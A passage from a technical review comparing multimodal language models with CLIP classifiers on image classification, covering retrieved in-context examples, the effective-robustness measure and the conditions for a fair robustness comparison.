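$C_c$ contains the examples of class $c$, and $\omega$ sets their weight. A language model can't take in the whole pool, so a small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, selects the $k$ pictures most similar to the new one. The language model then gets these pictures with their labels, followed by the new picture and all the class names as lettered options.

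The table gives average accuracy over the ten datasets. The last row is a control that answers with the most common label among the selected pictures.

| Model | No examples | $k = 4$ | $k = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 with Tip-Adapter | 72.9 | 75.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 61.3 | 68.1 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 61.2 | 61.3 | 76.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 38.5 | 50.5 | 67.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 55.8 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
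| Majority label, CLIP ViT-B/32 | – | 54.2 | 64.8 |

With 16 examples, Qwen2-VL nearly matches the largest CLIP. It also scores 14 points above the majority-label baseline, so it does more than copy the most common answer in its prompt. LLaVA-OneVision scores below that baseline.

The supplement to *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* reports that 16 random examples lowered Qwen2-VL's average accuracy from 61.3% to 12.6%. The gains from in-context examples therefore depend on using CLIP to select them. This is likely in part because the selected pictures also serve as a shortlist of labels. If CLIP finds 16 similar cars of five different models, Qwen2-VL can choose among five names instead of 196. On cars, its accuracy rose from 16.4% to 83.1%, while picking the most common label among the selected examples scored 54.5%. On satellite pictures, which have only ten classes,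 Qwen2-VL reached 53.8%, while the most common label scored 73.4%.

When CLIP selects the examples shown to the language model, part of the language model's gap on a shift set could come from CLIP, which may select unhelpful examples for a sketch it can't recognise. The source of the examples matters too, because labelled sketches would show the language model that a drawing of a goldfish counts as a goldfish, and photographs would not.

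Garosi and colleagues also tested open questions with 16 unlabelled pictures. In their method, CIRCLE, the model labels these pictures itself and revises each label several times in light of the others. They conclude that language models with CIRCLE beat contrastive methods such as CaSED. On cars and aircraft, CIRCLE raised the share of Phi-3.5-Vision's answers that a language-model judge accepted from 54.2% to 99.6%, compared with 47.1% for CaSED. But the semantic similarity between the answer and the correct label rose only from 29.5 to 33.0, still below CaSED's 38.5. CIRCLE returns a list of possible names, which Garosi and colleagues put into a sentence saying that the object is one of them. The judge may well have accepted any list with a plausible entry, so 99.6% is probably higher than the share of cars and aircraft that the model identified.

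### Effective robustness

Matching the formats still leaves the problem that accuracy on a shift set tends to rise with reference accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues addressed this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They plotted many ordinary ImageNet classifiers by their accuracy on the two sets and fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts shift accuracy from reference accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

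$$\rho = \text{accuracy on the shift set} - \beta(\text{accuracy on the reference set})$$

The curve is a straight line after a transformation of the accuracies that stretches the scale near 0 and 100%:

$$\operatorname{logit}\big(\beta(a)\big) = w \operatorname{logit}(a) + b, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A model with $\rho = 0$ is as robust as expected from its reference accuracy, and a model with a positive $\rho$ is more robust than expected.

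The curve comes from classifiers that chose among all the classes, and a converted test moves a model off that curve even if the model's vision is unchanged. Suppose a shift has $w = 1$ and $b = -1.56$, and a model lies exactly on the curve, with 76% accuracy on the reference set and 40% on the shift set. One conversion uses short lists, which remove 85% of the model's errors on each set. Another uses a long prompt, which turns 30% of its correct answers on each set into errors.

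| Test | Reference | Shift | Predicted shift accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 76.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Short lists | 96.4 | 91.0 | 84.9 | +6.1 |
| Long prompt | 53.2 | 28.0 | 19.3 | +8.7 |

Both conversions make the model look more robust, although one raises its scores and the other lowers them. A matching rule that rejects more correct answers on the shift set would make it look less robust.

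For short lists, a tester can fit a new curve by giving the baseline classifiers the same options. That doesn't work for the long prompt, because a classifier never gets an answer wrong by misreading a list. The baseline would have to be many language models tested with the same prompt. It would then show which models are unusually robust for a language model, but not whether they beat classifiers.

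The corrected labels also suggest that ordinary classifiers have learned some of ImageNet's labelling quirks, which raises their reference accuracy but probably helps them little on sketches. A language model that recognises objects equally well but hasn't learned the quirks has a lower reference accuracy, so the curve predicts too low an accuracy for it on sketches, and its effective robustness comes out too high.

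### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of robustness would give both kinds of model the same candidate names, with the same wording for the reference set and the shift set. The two sets would cover the same classes, with labels checked equally carefully. The tester would not choose images or distractors based on the errors of a tested model or its relatives. The tester would report the language model's score with and without mapping, and include that model's own encoder in the comparison where the developer has disclosed it. No study so far meets all these conditions.

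| Test | Same names for both kinds of model | Same classes in reference and shift set | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, short lists | yes | no shift set | string inclusion decides the score |
| ImageNet-D | no | unclear | CLIP's errors select pictures and distractors |
| 26 options, ImageNetV2 | yes | yes | class names worded differently, scores near 100% |
| 26 options, ObjectNet | yes | no | most classes have no ImageNet counterpart |
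| Kisel and colleagues, full list | yes | no shift set | long prompt |
| Ramachandran and colleagues, ImageNet-Sketch | yes | yes | treatment of out-of-list answers not stated |
| Ramachandran and colleagues, ImageNet-R | yes | no | reference score covers 1,000 classes |
| Garosi and colleagues | yes | no shift set | CLIP selects the examples |

The full-list test on ImageNet-Sketch comes closest. GPT-4o lost 9.9 points there, 1.2 fewer than OpenCLIP H's 11.1, but its reference accuracy was also seven points lower. If the long list made GPT-4o miss even an eighth of the answers it would otherwise have got right on each set, its gap without that loss would be 11.3 points, slightly larger than OpenCLIP H's.
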